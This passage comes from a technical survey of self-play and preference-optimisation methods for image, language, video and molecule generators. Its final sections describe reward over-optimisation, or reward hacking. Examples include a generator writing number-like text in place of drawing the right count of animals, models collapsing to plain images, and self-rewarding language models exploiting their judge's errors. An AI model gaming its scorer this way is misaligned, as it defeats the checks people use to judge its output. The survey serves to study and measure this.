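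This is at the edge of self-play, since the generator supplies neither the images nor the verdict. The winner is the same as in SPIN-Diffusion, but SPIN-Diffusion uses the generator's own image as the loser, and this changes what the generator learns. With exact probabilities and a perfect fit, the DPO half of the loss leads to

$$p(x \mid c) \propto p_{\text{ref}}(x \mid c)\left(\frac{p_{\text{set}}(x \mid c)}{p_{\text{set}}(x)}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

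The ratio is high for images that are much more common with this prompt than in the set as a whole. Classifier-free guidance exaggerates the same kind of difference during generation, so self-supervised DPO may partly build guidance into the weights. This push continues even after the generator matches the set, whereas in SPIN-Diffusion it would stop. Only the denoising half of the loss pulls the generator back towards the set.

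The results fit this explanation. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, self-supervised DPO raised the CLIP score, which measures how well an image matches its prompt, by 2.21 points, compared with 1.17 for supervised fine-tuning and 0.61 for the public Diffusion-DPO model. It raised ImageReward, multiplied by 100, from −14.81 to 71.00, compared with 45.03 for supervised fine-tuning and 4.13 for Diffusion-DPO. On SDXL, supervised fine-tuning made the model considerably worse, probably because the training images were no better than SDXL's own. Self-supervised DPO still improved SDXL and roughly matched Diffusion-DPO on PickScore, the aesthetic predictor and CLIP.

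The conference version, *Self-Supervised Direct Preference Optimization for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2025), says the method needs no "pre-generated images or manual ranking". But in the *SUDO* experiments, the winners were the images that users had preferred in Pick-a-Pic, so human choices still shaped the result. In their conference presentation, Peng and colleagues also say that the winner should meet human-aligned quality standards. Developers don't have to label pairs, but someone still has to find good images.

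### Rewarding confidence or uncertainty

A generator can also judge its own images without preference data, by measuring its confidence in them. SOLACE, from *Improving Text to Image Generation with Intrinsic Self Confidence Rewards*, measures this confidence by how accurately the generator recovers noise added to its images. It trains the generator with GRPO, and the reward is the negative logarithm of the recovery error, averaged over several noise levels. All 16 images in a group receive the same eight noise samples, so differences in reward come from the images.

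On Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, SOLACE raised GenEval from 0.65 to 0.71 and accuracy on written text from 0.61 to 0.67. The training prompts came from the text task, so the GenEval gain is better evidence of general improvement than the text gain. Automated scores for human preference hardly changed, with PickScore going from 22.34 to 22.41 and HPSv2.1 from 0.279 to 0.278. But in a study with 40 people and about 3,600 responses, users preferred the tuned model on both realism and match to the prompt.

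SOLACE does not subtract a reference model's error, so its reward is higher for the blue sky than for the street scene. The generator can therefore raise its reward by making plainer images. When the researchers trained on more than the last 60% of the denoising steps, or sampled the images without classifier-free guidance, the generator collapsed to textureless images whose added noise was trivial to predict.

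Chen, Ban and colleagues (2026), in *IRIS*, reward a model for being less confident. They train Janus-Pro, which here writes a description of the picture and then generates the image tokens. Before each token, the model gives every possible token a probability. They measure confidence by self-certainty, the KL divergence from a uniform distribution to these probabilities. With only four possible tokens, self-certainty would be 0 if all were equally likely, 0.43 if one had a probability of 70% and the others 10% each, and 2.08 if one had 97% and the others 1% each.

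Chen, Ban and colleagues noticed that training on external image rewards lowered Janus-Pro's self-certainty on image tokens, whereas training a language model on mathematics raised its self-certainty. They therefore rewarded low self-certainty. Very certain models produced simple, uniform pictures, and less certain ones produced more detail. Rewarding high certainty on the image tokens quickly made the results worse.

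More uncertainty is not always better, because a model that chose tokens completely at random would get the highest possible reward. When the researchers maximised the reward directly by gradient descent, Janus-Pro produced meaningless images within a few hundred steps. GRPO avoided this, probably because it favours only the least certain of the outputs the model already produces.

In a one-billion-parameter model, IRIS raised the average T2I-CompBench score from 0.334 to 0.378, matching T2I-R1, a version trained on four external rewards together. On WISE, a test of world knowledge, it raised the score from 0.278 to 0.376, slightly higher than with any single external reward. The advantage largely disappeared in the seven-billion-parameter model. There, IRIS raised the WISE score only from 0.469 to 0.471, while training with ORM, a fine-tuned judge of prompt alignment, raised it to 0.485.

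SOLACE and IRIS measure confidence at different points, so they do not directly contradict each other. SOLACE measures how well a finished image fits what the model has learned, while the self-certainty measure in IRIS reflects how many options the model leaves open before it chooses each token. A generator could give many breeds of dog similar probabilities and still produce a finished image of a dog that it can denoise accurately.

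Favouring images that the model already reconstructs well tends to reduce the variety of its output, while favouring uncertainty increases it. In both sets of experiments, too much confidence led to plain images. Whether it is better to reward confidence or uncertainty may depend on the starting model, and Chen, Ban and colleagues leave diffusion models for future work.

### Recovering the prompt from the image

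Models that both generate and interpret images offer another way to judge. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Read It Back*, measure how easily such a model could recover the prompt from the picture. The program gives the model the image and then the prompt one token at a time, recording the probability of each next token. The reward is the average log-probability:

$$R(c,x) = \frac{1}{T-1}\sum_{t=1}^{T-1} \log p(c_{t+1} \mid c_1,\dots,c_t,\,x)$$

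If the prompt asks for two cats and the picture contains five, the probability of the word "two" drops. Common words are easy to predict whatever the picture shows, so they add the same amount to the score of every image for that prompt, and this amount cancels when the algorithm compares images within a group.

Huang and colleagues call the reward SpectraReward, or Self-SpectraReward when the generator's own image-reading half supplies the probabilities. They trained BAGEL, which both reads and generates images, with itself and eight external models as judges. The table shows a selection of the results. TIIF-Bench tests how well a model follows short and long instructions.

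| Judge | How it scores | GenEval | TIIF, short | TIIF, long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original BAGEL) | – | 84.0 | 75.2 | 78.6 |
| BAGEL | Probability of the prompt | 89.5 | 85.1 | 84.3 |
| Qwen3-VL, 8 billion parameters | Probability of the prompt | 87.8 | 85.0 | 83.8 |
| Qwen3-VL, 30 billion | Probability of the prompt | 88.3 | 85.2 | 84.8 |
| Qwen3-VL, 235 billion | Probability of the prompt | 86.8 | 84.3 | 83.4 |

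BAGEL did as well judging itself as it did with the best external judge, and better than with a judge about 30 times larger. Huang and colleagues suggest that its two halves work well together because they share their training data and image encoder. This is plausible, and OmniGen2, another combined model, gave a similar result. Its average over four benchmarks rose from 79.70 to 83.72 with a 30-billion-parameter judge and to 84.85 with its own 3-billion-parameter reader. But the margins are small, and a larger judge may be worse at this task. A Gemma model without instruction tuning was a better judge on GenEval than the instruction-tuned version.

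The method of extracting the judgement mattered much more than the size of the judge. In a separate comparison, asking the judge for a rating from 1 to 5 lowered GenEval to 77.7 and the short TIIF score to 67.5, both well below the untrained model. Using the probability that the judge would answer "yes" when asked whether the image matched the prompt gave 83.1 and 77.4. A model may be able to judge an image but be bad at expressing that judgement as a number. This is a reason for caution about loops such as UniCorn's, in which the model rates its own images from 0 to 10.

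These benchmarks mainly test whether images match their prompts. The prompt can be as easy to recover from an ugly picture of two cats as from a beautiful one, so the results are not evidence that people would find the images more attractive.

### Can a model correct its own errors?

A natural objection is that a generator judging itself has no new information and can therefore only amplify its errors. The KL formula makes this precise for one simple case. If the reward is the original generator's own log-probability, the ideal solution becomes

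$$p^*(x \mid c) \propto p_{\text{ref}}(x \mid c)^{\,1+1/\beta}$$

With $\beta = 1$, this squares every probability before rescaling. Suppose a generator can draw only two versions of a hand, one correct and one with six fingers. If it draws the correct one 90% of the time, training raises this to 98.8%, but a starting rate of 10% falls to 1.2%. Self-judging of this kind amplifies whatever the generator does most often, including its habitual mistakes, so it only helps remove occasional ones.

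The objection is therefore too strong as a general claim. SOLACE and Self-SpectraReward made real gains on GenEval, a test that neither method used as its reward. Both generators seem to have learned more about images than their typical output showed. BAGEL's image-reading half also learned from text about pictures during its original training, so it can detect some mistakes that the generating half makes regularly. The loop is closed only in that no new information enters during the final training.

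Updating the judge can also help. SOLACE did better when the current generator scored the images than when a frozen copy did, with text accuracy of 0.67 against 0.61. Training with the frozen copy did not improve text accuracy.

But the experiments also support the worry behind the objection. SAIL's judge became less accurate without human pairs, SOLACE could collapse to blank textures, and directly optimising the IRIS reward produced nonsense. The successful runs were all constrained in some way, such as by retained human data, a KL penalty or a limit on which steps to train. They were also short (three rounds for SAIL on Stable Diffusion 1.5, 380 training steps for BAGEL and 800 for IRIS), so they are weak evidence about longer training.

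Taste is harder to improve this way than correctness. A model may be able to check whether a picture contains two cats, but its own confidence is a weak guide to which of two good pictures people prefer. The SOLACE paper acknowledges that confidence does not align strongly with human preference. When SOLACE was applied to a model trained with Flow-GRPO on PickScore, GenEval recovered from 0.54 to 0.77, but PickScore fell from 23.50 to 22.73, losing about two-thirds of the gain Flow-GRPO had made over the original model.

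### Critics that train against the generator

A co-trained critic brings in outside information through reference images. The idea comes from generative adversarial networks (GANs), in which a critic learns to tell real images from generated ones while the generator learns to fool it. If $D(x)$ is the critic's estimate of the probability that an image is real, the ideal critic is

$$D(x) = \frac{p_{\text{set}}(x)}{p_{\text{set}}(x) + p_{\text{gen}}(x)}$$

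Suppose 60% of the generator's images are oversaturated, compared with 10% of the reference images. The ideal critic gives an oversaturated image a score of $0.1/(0.1+0.6) = 14\%$ and any other image 69%, so the generator learns to use less saturated colour. Once only 10% of its images are oversaturated, both kinds score 50%, so the critic no longer favours less saturation. A fixed scorer with a bias for or against strong colour would still reward the generator for changing its saturation.

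Adv-GRPO, the method in *The Image as Its Own Reward*, combines a co-trained critic with Flow-GRPO. Unlike a traditional GAN, which sends the critic's gradient back into the generator, Adv-GRPO uses only the critic's scores, which it compares within groups of 16 images for the same prompt. The base model is Stable Diffusion 3. Qwen-Image, a newer generator, made eight reference images for each prompt.

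One version uses PickScore as its initial critic, although PickScore gave low scores to many high-quality reference images. While the references score higher on average than the generated images, PickScore stays fixed and the method is ordinary RLHF. When the generated images score higher on average, this is treated as a sign of reward hacking, and the last two layers of PickScore's image network are retrained to score references high and generated images low.

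Another version uses DINOv2, a network that learned visual features without human preference labels. DINOv2 stays frozen, and a small classifier on top learns to separate reference images from generated ones. The classifier scores both the whole image and randomly chosen patches, so it can respond to composition and fine detail. It trains for ten steps for every step of the generator.

Twelve experts compared pairs of images, with 100 prompts for each reward setting. The win rates refer to several different models and baselines:

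| Adv-GRPO's critic | Baseline | Judged on | Adv-GRPO's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| PickScore, updated | Flow-GRPO with fixed PickScore | Quality | 70.0% |
| PickScore, updated | Original Stable Diffusion 3 | Aesthetics | 72.6% |
| DINO | Original Stable Diffusion 3 | Aesthetics | 72.4% |
| DINO | Flow-GRPO with DINO similarity | Quality | 66.3% |
| DINO | Flow-GRPO with fixed PickScore | Quality | 93.5% |

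The abstract presents the 70.0% and 72.4% figures together as wins over Flow-GRPO and Stable Diffusion 3, but they come from two separately trained models. The introduction labels the 70.0% as aesthetics, while the abstract and results section label it as quality. With 100 prompts, the margin of error is about nine percentage points, so all five results are clearly better than an even split.

The comparison with fixed PickScore is the most direct evidence for updating the judge. The two models had almost the same PickScore, 22.78 for Adv-GRPO and 22.82 for Flow-GRPO, but the experts preferred the quality of Adv-GRPO's images. Even with updating, the PickScore version still had somewhat lower image quality than the original Stable Diffusion 3, perhaps because most of PickScore stayed fixed, although its aesthetics were better. The DINO version improved on the original model in quality, aesthetics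 and prompt alignment.

Adv-GRPO's DINO version is closely related to SPIN-Diffusion. The ideal critic's output depends only on $p_{\text{set}}/p_{\text{gen}}$, the ratio that SPIN-Diffusion's test estimates, and both methods ideally stop when the generator matches the distribution of the reference set. Unlike SPIN-Diffusion, Adv-GRPO needs an extra network, but that network can contribute visual knowledge the generator lacks, and it responds to changes in the generator within a few steps rather than once a round.

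Both methods are also limited by their reference images. Qwen-Image is a stronger generator than Stable Diffusion 3, so some of Adv-GRPO's improvement must be distillation, as it was when SPIN-Diffusion learned from Pick-a-Pic. The experts still preferred the DINO version to supervised fine-tuning more than 70% of the time on both quality and aesthetics. If that baseline used the same reference images, the critic added something beyond imitation. However, the critic rewards resemblance to whatever references it is given. With anime pictures as the reference set, the same procedure turned Stable Diffusion 3 into an anime generator.

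## The same comparison in text, video and molecule generators

Several of the image methods began as methods for language models, where self-play, RLHF and DPO are easier to compare. A language model writes a response one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and it gives every possible next token a probability. The probability of a whole response $y$ to a prompt $x$ is the product of these:

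$$p(y \mid x) = \prod_i p(y_i \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{i-1})$$

The DPO and self-play losses can therefore use exact probabilities, so a difference between two methods cannot come from the denoising approximation. Some language benchmarks also have known correct answers, which lets researchers evaluate a model without a learned scorer. But for open-ended writing, most of the studies below use another language model as the judge.

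### SPIN on a language model

In *Self-Play Fine-Tuning Converts Weak Language Models to Strong Language Models*, Chen, Deng and colleagues (2024) introduced SPIN, the method that SPIN-Diffusion adapts to images. They started from a 7-billion-parameter model that Hugging Face had fine-tuned on UltraChat200k, a set of about 200,000 dialogues. In each round, the model answered 50,000 prompts from that set, and training treated the set's answers as winners and the model's answers as losers. From the second round on, training also included the previous round's pairs.

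The table gives scores on the Open LLM Leaderboard, a group of six tests. GSM8K consists of school mathematics problems, TruthfulQA tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions, and MMLU covers academic knowledge.

| Model | GSM8K | TruthfulQA | MMLU | Average of six tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 26.76 | 43.73 | 60.92 | 58.14 |
| One more pass of supervised fine-tuning | 25.85 | 44.39 | 57.89 | 57.23 |
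| DPO | 33.43 | 55.19 | 58.52 | 61.31 |
| SPIN, round 1 | 35.10 | 49.18 | 60.03 | 60.80 |
| SPIN, round 2 | 35.78 | 55.17 | 59.34 | 62.12 |
| SPIN, round 3 | 38.06 | 54.91 | 59.93 | 62.97 |
| SPIN, round 4 | 38.97 | 54.90 | 59.99 | 63.16 |

The DPO model learned from about 62,000 new preference pairs judged by GPT-4, whereas SPIN used no new data. SPIN was slightly behind DPO after one round and 1.85 points ahead after four. GSM8K and TruthfulQA account for more than three-quarters of SPIN's total gain. When Chen, Deng and colleagues ran DPO on top of the finished SPIN model, the average rose to 64.05, so the model could still learn something from the preference pairs that it had not learned through self-play.

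The comparison with supervised fine-tuning is more striking, because more training on the same answers made the model worse. Those answers came from UltraChat, whose dialogues were generated by OpenAI's models, although the paper describes them as human-written. Some of SPIN's gain may therefore come from imitating a stronger model, and the same may be true of SPIN-Diffusion.

The average rose by 2.66, 1.32, 0.85 and 0.19 points in the four rounds. Chen, Deng and colleagues take the shrinking gains as a sign that the model was reaching its limit, which fits their proof that the loop stops once the model matches the target data. But they also cut the learning rate to a fifth for the last two rounds and raised $\beta$ from 0.1 to 5 in the final one. Both changes make updates smaller, so they probably explain part of the levelling off. There is better evidence that the rounds themselves matter,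 since longer training on the first round's data never reached the second round's score.

### When preferences run in circles

SPIN uses a fixed set of good answers instead of preference labels. Another form of self-play uses preferences but doesn't assume that each output has a single score.

Suppose a prompt has three possible answers, A, B and C. Among the people judging them, 35% prefer A to B, another 35% prefer B to C, and the remaining 30% prefer C to A. Each group has no preference within the other two pairs and chooses at random. This example puts specific numbers on one from *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2023). The table gives the share of people who choose each row's answer over each column's.

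| | Against A | Against B | Against C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 67.5% | 35% |
| B | 32.5% | 50% | 67.5% |
| C | 65% | 32.5% | 50% |
| 35% A, 30% B, 35% C | 50% | 50% | 50% |

Most people prefer A to B, most prefer B to C, and most prefer C to A, although no individual's preferences are circular. No set of scores can fit these preferences, because A would have to score higher than B, B higher than C, and C higher than A. A Bradley-Terry model fitted to equal numbers of each comparison puts A slightly ahead, since A wins 51.25% of its comparisons with the other two. A generator that maximised this reward without a KL penalty would always answer A, even though 65% of people prefer C to A.

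The last row shows an alternative. A generator that gives A 35% of the time, B 30% and C 35% ties with each answer, so no other strategy can beat it more than half the time. Such a strategy is a Nash equilibrium, and its general definition is

$$p^* = \arg\max_p \min_{p'} P(p \succ p')$$

where $P(p \succ p')$ is the probability that a person prefers a response from $p$ to one from $p'$. Von Neumann's minimax theorem guarantees that an equilibrium exists when there are finitely many answers.

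Munos and colleagues argue that the mixture represents a divided population better than a single answer does. The mixture is also more stable, because a tiny change in the size of the groups can switch the best-scoring answer but changes the mixture only slightly. But part of this advantage depends on a weak KL penalty. If the reference model gives each answer a third of the time, RLHF with $\beta = 0.1$ would produce A about 45% of the time. The equilibrium also does not match answers to people, so someone who prefers C to A still gets A 35% of the time.

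### Nash learning from human feedback

Munos and colleagues replace the reward model with a preference model that predicts which of two responses people will prefer. The generator then plays against itself, and the preference model's prediction determines which response wins.

Simple updates can circle the equilibrium without settling. As A becomes common, the generator moves towards C, then towards B, and then back towards A. The average of all the past generators may still converge, but storing many copies of a large model is expensive. Their algorithm, Nash-MD, instead uses an opponent $\tilde p_t$ that mixes the current generator $p_t$ with the reference model:

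$$\tilde p_t \propto p_t^{\,1-\eta\tau}\,p_{\text{ref}}^{\,\eta\tau}, \qquad p_{t+1}(y) \propto \tilde p_t(y)\,e^{\,\eta P(y \succ \tilde p_t)}$$

Here $\eta$ is the step size and $\tau$ the weight of a KL penalty on both players. Munos and colleagues prove that the KL distance between the latest generator and the equilibrium of the penalised game shrinks at least as fast as $1/T$ over $T$ steps. The proof applies to a generator represented as a table of probabilities, not as a neural network.

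They tested a neural version on summarising online posts, with PaLM 2, a large language model, as the judge. The best variant's summaries won 59.8% of comparisons with those of an RLHF model. A variant that played only against its current self won 48.9%, and one that trained only against the original model won 14.8%, although it beat the original model 94.3% of the time. The last variant's results suggest that a fixed opponent soon becomes too easy to beat, as the original model did in the SPIN-Diffusion tests.

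Munos and colleagues say these results do not establish that Nash learning is better than RLHF. The two methods relied on different learned judges, and the researchers did not tune either method's settings thoroughly. The 59.8% is also the best result from several variants, so it is a somewhat optimistic estimate.

### SPPO

Wu, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Play Preference Optimization for Language Model Alignment*, developed a simpler method, SPPO, that fits into the same kind of training run as DPO. Its ideal update is

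$$p_{t+1}(y \mid x) \propto p_t(y \mid x)\,e^{\,\eta P(y \succ p_t \mid x)}$$

This resembles the formula for RLHF, but the reward is the response's win rate against the current generator, so it changes every round. Suppose the generator in the example above produces A 80% of the time and B and C 10% each. Against that generator, A wins 50% of the time, B 38% and C 60%, so the update favours C, whereas the fitted Bradley-Terry reward would still favour A.

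To train a network, SPPO takes the logarithm of the update and minimises

$$\left(\log\frac{p_\theta(y \mid x)}{p_t(y \mid x)} - \eta\left(\hat P(y \succ p_t \mid x) - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)\right)^2$$

where $\hat P$ is the response's average win rate against a few sampled responses. A response that wins half the time should keep its probability, one that wins more often should gain, and one that wins less often should lose. The $\tfrac12$ replaces a normalising constant that would be expensive to estimate. DPO fits only the gap between winner and loser, so it can reduce the probability of both. SPPO sets a separate target for each, which discourages this.

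In the experiments, Mistral-7B-Instruct generated five answers to each of about 20,000 prompts per round. PairRM, a preference model with 0.4 billion parameters, compared the answers, and SPPO trained the model on the best and worst. The table shows win rates against GPT-4-Turbo on the 805 prompts of AlpacaEval 2.0. GPT-4-Turbo is also the judge and tends to rate longer answers higher, so the win rates are adjusted for answer length. IPO is a variant of DPO with a squared loss. All three methods generated new answers each round.

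| Method | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Average length after round 3 (start: 1,676) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 17.11% | 23.81% | 24.23% | 22.30% | 2,189 |
| IPO | 17.11% | 23.78% | 21.08% | 20.06% | 2,760 |
| SPPO | 17.11% | 24.79% | 26.89% | 28.53% | 2,163 |

SPPO kept improving while the other two declined, but its lead over DPO depends on the implementation. A public model from the company Snorkel, also trained with three rounds of DPO using PairRM, scored 26.39%, which is closer to SPPO's score than to that of the DPO run in the table.

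SPPO's gains were uneven, although the paper's introduction describes them as consistent across benchmarks. On MT-Bench, a test of two-turn conversations, the score fell from 7.51 to 7.21 in the first round and only passed its starting level in the third, at 7.59. On the Open LLM Leaderboard, the average peaked at 66.75 in the second round and then fell to 66.40, still above the original 65.74. DPO's average ended lower, at 64.52, and its GSM8K score dropped from 41.93 to 32.30.

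The theory also gives little assurance about these runs. Wu, Sun and colleagues prove that the average of all the generators approaches the equilibrium over many rounds, with a step size that depends on the number of rounds. They ran only three rounds, with a fixed $\eta$ of 1,000, and kept the last generator. PairRM was trained on human preferences, so SPPO is closer to RLHF with a pairwise judge than to SPIN, although they describe the method as free of strong external supervision.

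Later work has adjusted both the loss and the way the game is solved. *S-SPPO* (2026) argues that SPPO's win rates are poorly calibrated as training targets, and corrects them according to how similar the winning and losing responses are in meaning. *Inference-Time Nash Alignment* (2026) samples $N$ responses to each prompt, compares them in pairs, and finds an approximate equilibrium among them. This avoids training the model, but the number of comparisons grows with $N^2$ and the user has to wait for them.

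### A Nash method for image generators

A version for images appeared as a preprint in May 2026. Hu, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Towards General Preference Alignment*, call it Diffusion Nash Preference Optimization (Diff.-NPO). In each round, the generator makes eight images per prompt, and the best and worst form a pair. The loss is the Diffusion-DPO loss with one change. Where DPO compares the generator with the reference model, Diff.-NPO compares it with a weighted combination:

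$$\gamma \log p_{\text{ref}} + (1-\gamma)\log p_{\text{prev}}$$

With $\gamma = 1$ this is online DPO, and with $\gamma = 0$ the generator is compared only with its previous copy. An even mixture worked best overall in the tests. The table shows results for Stable Diffusion 1.5 on Pick-a-Pic prompts.

| Method | PickScore | HPSv2 | CLIP | ImageReward | LAION aesthetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 20.68 | 26.74 | 33.23 | 0.050 | 5.51 |
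| Online DPO | 21.26 | 27.79 | 34.62 | 0.686 | 5.75 |
| SPIN-Diffusion, public model | 21.43 | 27.65 | 32.54 | 0.446 | 5.97 |
| Diff.-NPO | 21.48 | 28.02 | 34.61 | 0.890 | 5.88 |

The five scorers in the table also determined the training pairs, through the average of their rankings. This makes the comparison unfair to SPIN-Diffusion, which was not trained on those scorers. The comparison with online DPO is fairer because both methods used the same kind of labels, and it suggests that adding the previous copy helps. On SDXL, Diff.-NPO again led online DPO, by 1.260 to 1.125 on ImageReward but by only 22.78 to 22.71 on PickScore. There is no human evaluation.

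The experiment also does not test the main argument for Nash methods, which is that they allow for circular preferences. An average rank puts the eight images in a single order from best to worst, so the labels within a group can never be circular. Hu and colleagues have good evidence for a better-regularised form of online DPO, but not that allowing for circular preferences improves images.

### Language models that judge themselves

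Other researchers let the model supply the preferences as well as the answers. Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, prompted Llama 2 70B to score its own answers, trained it with DPO on the resulting pairs, and repeated this for three rounds. They report that the model improved at both following instructions and judging answers.

Its AlpacaEval 2.0 win rate rose from 9.94% after the first round to 15.38% after the second and 20.44% after the third, without levelling off, according to figures that Wu, Sun and colleagues collected. But the average answer also grew from 1,092 to 2,552 characters, and the win rates are not corrected for length, so some of the increase may reflect the judge's bias towards long answers.

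Saturation is nevertheless a known problem with the method. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey, attributes it to the judge failing to improve along with the answers. The feedback then stops being useful, and the model starts to exploit the judge's errors. A follow-up method, Meta-Rewarding, therefore has the model also evaluate its own judgements and trains it on both answering and judging. *Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) reports that earlier self-rewarding methods did poorly on mathematics, and has the model judge each step of a solution separately.

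The theoretical analysis *Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026) studies a simplified loop of this kind, in which the reward for a response is its log-probability under the current model. The current model is also the reference model for the next round. As with image generators, training amplifies whatever the model already does most often. If a model gives one answer 60% of the time and another 40%, then with $\beta = 1$ the first rises to 69% after one round, 84% after two and 96% after three, so later rounds can change very little.

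The choice of prompts also matters. *Revisiting Self-Play Preference Optimization* (2025) measured a prompt's difficulty by the average reward of several sampled responses, where a lower average means a harder prompt. Training on hard prompts gave worse results than training on easy ones, though the gap nearly closed for stronger models. Adding hard prompts to the easy ones slightly reduced performance. Neither ordering the prompts by difficulty nor building better pairs solved the problem, but training on a small selection of easy prompts helped.

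One likely explanation is that a weak model's best answer to a hard prompt is often still bad, so training on the winner improves the model little. Group Preference Optimization had the same problem when Wan2.1 could hardly render text. But a low average reward could also mean that the scorer undervalues good answers to that kind of prompt, and this measure of difficulty cannot distinguish bad answers from undervalued ones.

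### On-policy and off-policy training

*Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* (Google DeepMind, 2024) examined whether preference training needs fresh samples. Online methods, which use them, clearly did better than offline ones. Neither the coverage nor the quality of the offline data was enough to explain the gap.

They also found that models trained offline were better than models trained online at telling which of two responses people prefer, but worse at writing good responses. This fits the DPO loss, which trains a model to rank pairs.

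*Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (2024) gives an extreme example with three possible responses, the third of which the reference model never produces. The preference data only ranks the first response above the second, so the DPO loss depends only on the ratio of their probabilities. A model that produces the first response 10% of the time, the second never and the third 90% of the time therefore reaches the minimum loss. PPO, with its KL penalty, would avoid the third response and always choose the first. The example shows that DPO can shift probability to responses missing from the preference data, but it doesn't show how often this happens in a large model.

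Fresh samples are not always sufficient, though. In the SPPO experiments, DPO generated new answers every round and still declined in the third.

Older samples are not always harmful. *Diffusion Fine-Tuning via Reparameterized Policy Gradient of the Soft Q-Function* (Kang, Lee and colleagues, 2025) stores an image generator's earlier samples so that training can reuse rare images that are varied and have high rewards. The loss remains valid for these samples, and a KL penalty limits the drift from the original model. The generator's earlier samples may also be more useful than images from an unrelated model, because they are more likely to contain the generator's mistakes.

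### Video and molecules

Video generators use much the same training methods as image generators, but the scorer must also judge motion. Xue and colleagues applied DanceGRPO to the text-to-video model HunyuanVideo, with rewards from VideoAlign, a learned scorer that rates visual quality and motion separately. They report that the visual rating rose by 56% and the motion rating by 181%. Both are gains on the reward used in training, and percentage changes mean little for a score with an arbitrary zero point.

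An early and influential case from chemistry is REINVENT, which Olivecrona, Blaschke and colleagues described in *Molecular De-Novo Design through Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2017). Their generator writes molecules as strings of characters. They first trained it on known molecules, then repeatedly sampled new ones, scored them with $s(y)$ and trained the generator towards

$$\log p_{\text{target}}(y) = \log p_{\text{ref}}(y) + k\,s(y)$$

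by minimising the squared difference between the two sides' log-probabilities, with the generator's own in place of the target. Apart from a normalising constant, this is the KL formula for RLHF with $\beta = 1/k$, and the squared loss resembles SPPO's. In one test, the score was a classifier's prediction of whether a molecule would act on a dopamine receptor. After training, the classifier predicted that more than 95% of the generated molecules would be active.

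That figure has the same weakness as a high PickScore, because the classifier was also the training reward. But the generator also produced molecules that were absent from both models' training data and that laboratory tests had already shown to be active. This is much stronger evidence that the generator had learned something about the receptor and not only about the classifier.

Simulation is cheaper than laboratory testing, but a simulator is also an approximation, and a generator can exploit its errors. A laboratory test measures the property directly, apart from experimental error, and its result does not depend on taste. Testing every sample this way would be too slow and expensive, so training usually still relies on a learned predictor. Kang and colleagues use images to study a related problem, in which the generator must improve with a limited number of reward queries. In molecular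 design, a developer can test a few molecules from each round, stop when predicted and measured activity diverge, and add the new measurements to the predictor's training data before continuing.

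## Reward over-optimisation: what has been measured

*Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment* (2026) defines over-optimisation, also called reward hacking, as rising reward scores on images that people judge to be worse. Image researchers use several imperfect tests to find out when this happens, because they have no equivalent of the laboratory test that shows a chemist whether a molecule with a high predicted score works.

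### How researchers detect it

The easiest check for over-optimisation is to train on one scorer and track the score from another. In *Confronting Reward Overoptimization for Diffusion Models*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) plot the held-out score against the training reward rather than training time, because a method could otherwise look safe only because it learns slowly. When a generator starts to exploit the training scorer, the curve flattens or falls.

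Since the two scorers may share errors, researchers also check whether the images match their prompts, for example with an object detector, and whether they still vary. A common measure of variety is LPIPS (Learned Perceptual Image Patch Similarity), which compares the features that a neural network extracts from two images. If the average LPIPS distance between images generated from the same prompt with different random seeds is near zero, the model is producing nearly the same image whatever the seed. Bad images can also differ from one another, so a high distance does not show that the images are good. Human raters can notice problems that these measures miss, but collecting their ratings at every stage of a training run costs too much.

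### Scaling laws from language models

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) avoided the expense of collecting human preference labels by using a large "gold" reward model in place of people. They used its labels to train smaller reward models, called proxies. They then optimised a language model's answers against a proxy and tracked how the gold model scored those answers.

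They measured how far the model had moved by $d = \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$, the square root of its KL divergence from the starting model. Two formulas fitted the change in the gold score:

$$R_{\text{best of } n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

The first formula applies to generating $n$ answers and keeping the one the proxy scores highest, and the second applies to reinforcement learning. In both, $\alpha$ sets the early gain and $\beta$ sets how quickly over-optimisation cancels it. Each method and proxy has its own constants. This $\beta$ is not the weight of the KL penalty.

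If $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.25$ for best-of-$n$, the gold score peaks at $d = 2$, with a gain of 1. Best-of-$n$ has a KL divergence of about $\log n - (n-1)/n$, so $d = 2$ corresponds to choosing from about 150 answers. Choosing from about 22,000 would raise $d$ to 3 and reduce the gain to 0.75, even though the proxy's score would be higher.

Larger proxy reward models and more training labels allowed a higher gold score. Reinforcement learning needed far more KL divergence than best-of-$n$ for a similar gain. Gao and colleagues therefore warn against using KL alone to compare how much two methods have optimised.

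DPO can also over-optimise, even though it has no separate reward model to exploit. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) trained language models with DPO and two related losses. As the models moved further from their starting point, their win rates, judged by another language model, rose and then fell. The decline often began during the first pass through the data, and the formula for over-optimisation in reinforcement learning fitted the curves well. This is probably because DPO's implicit reward is also fitted to a limited set of preference pairs and can be wrong about outputs they do not cover.

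### Early failures in image generators

DDPO produced some of the first clear examples of over-optimisation in images. When larger JPEG files earned more reward, the generator eventually produced only high-frequency noise, which compresses badly. In another test, the prompt asked for a certain number of animals and the vision-language model LLaVA supplied the reward. The generator learned to put text resembling the number in the picture instead of drawing the right number of animals. One image had "sixx ttutttas" written above eight turtles.

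A program can measure file size exactly, so the noise resulted from a badly chosen reward rather than a scoring error. The turtles scored well because of an error in the scorer, which is the greater danger with learned preferences. Over-optimisation was milder in a DDPO run on ImageReward with four prompts. For one prompt, "four wolves in the park", the held-out aesthetic score began to fall within 25,000 scored images, but the pictures still looked good after 20,000.

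DRaFT collapsed to nearly identical images under the LAION aesthetic predictor because the predictor does not take the prompt as input. The prompts were the names of 45 animals, but nothing in the reward favoured a different picture for each animal, so one high-scoring image could serve for all of them.

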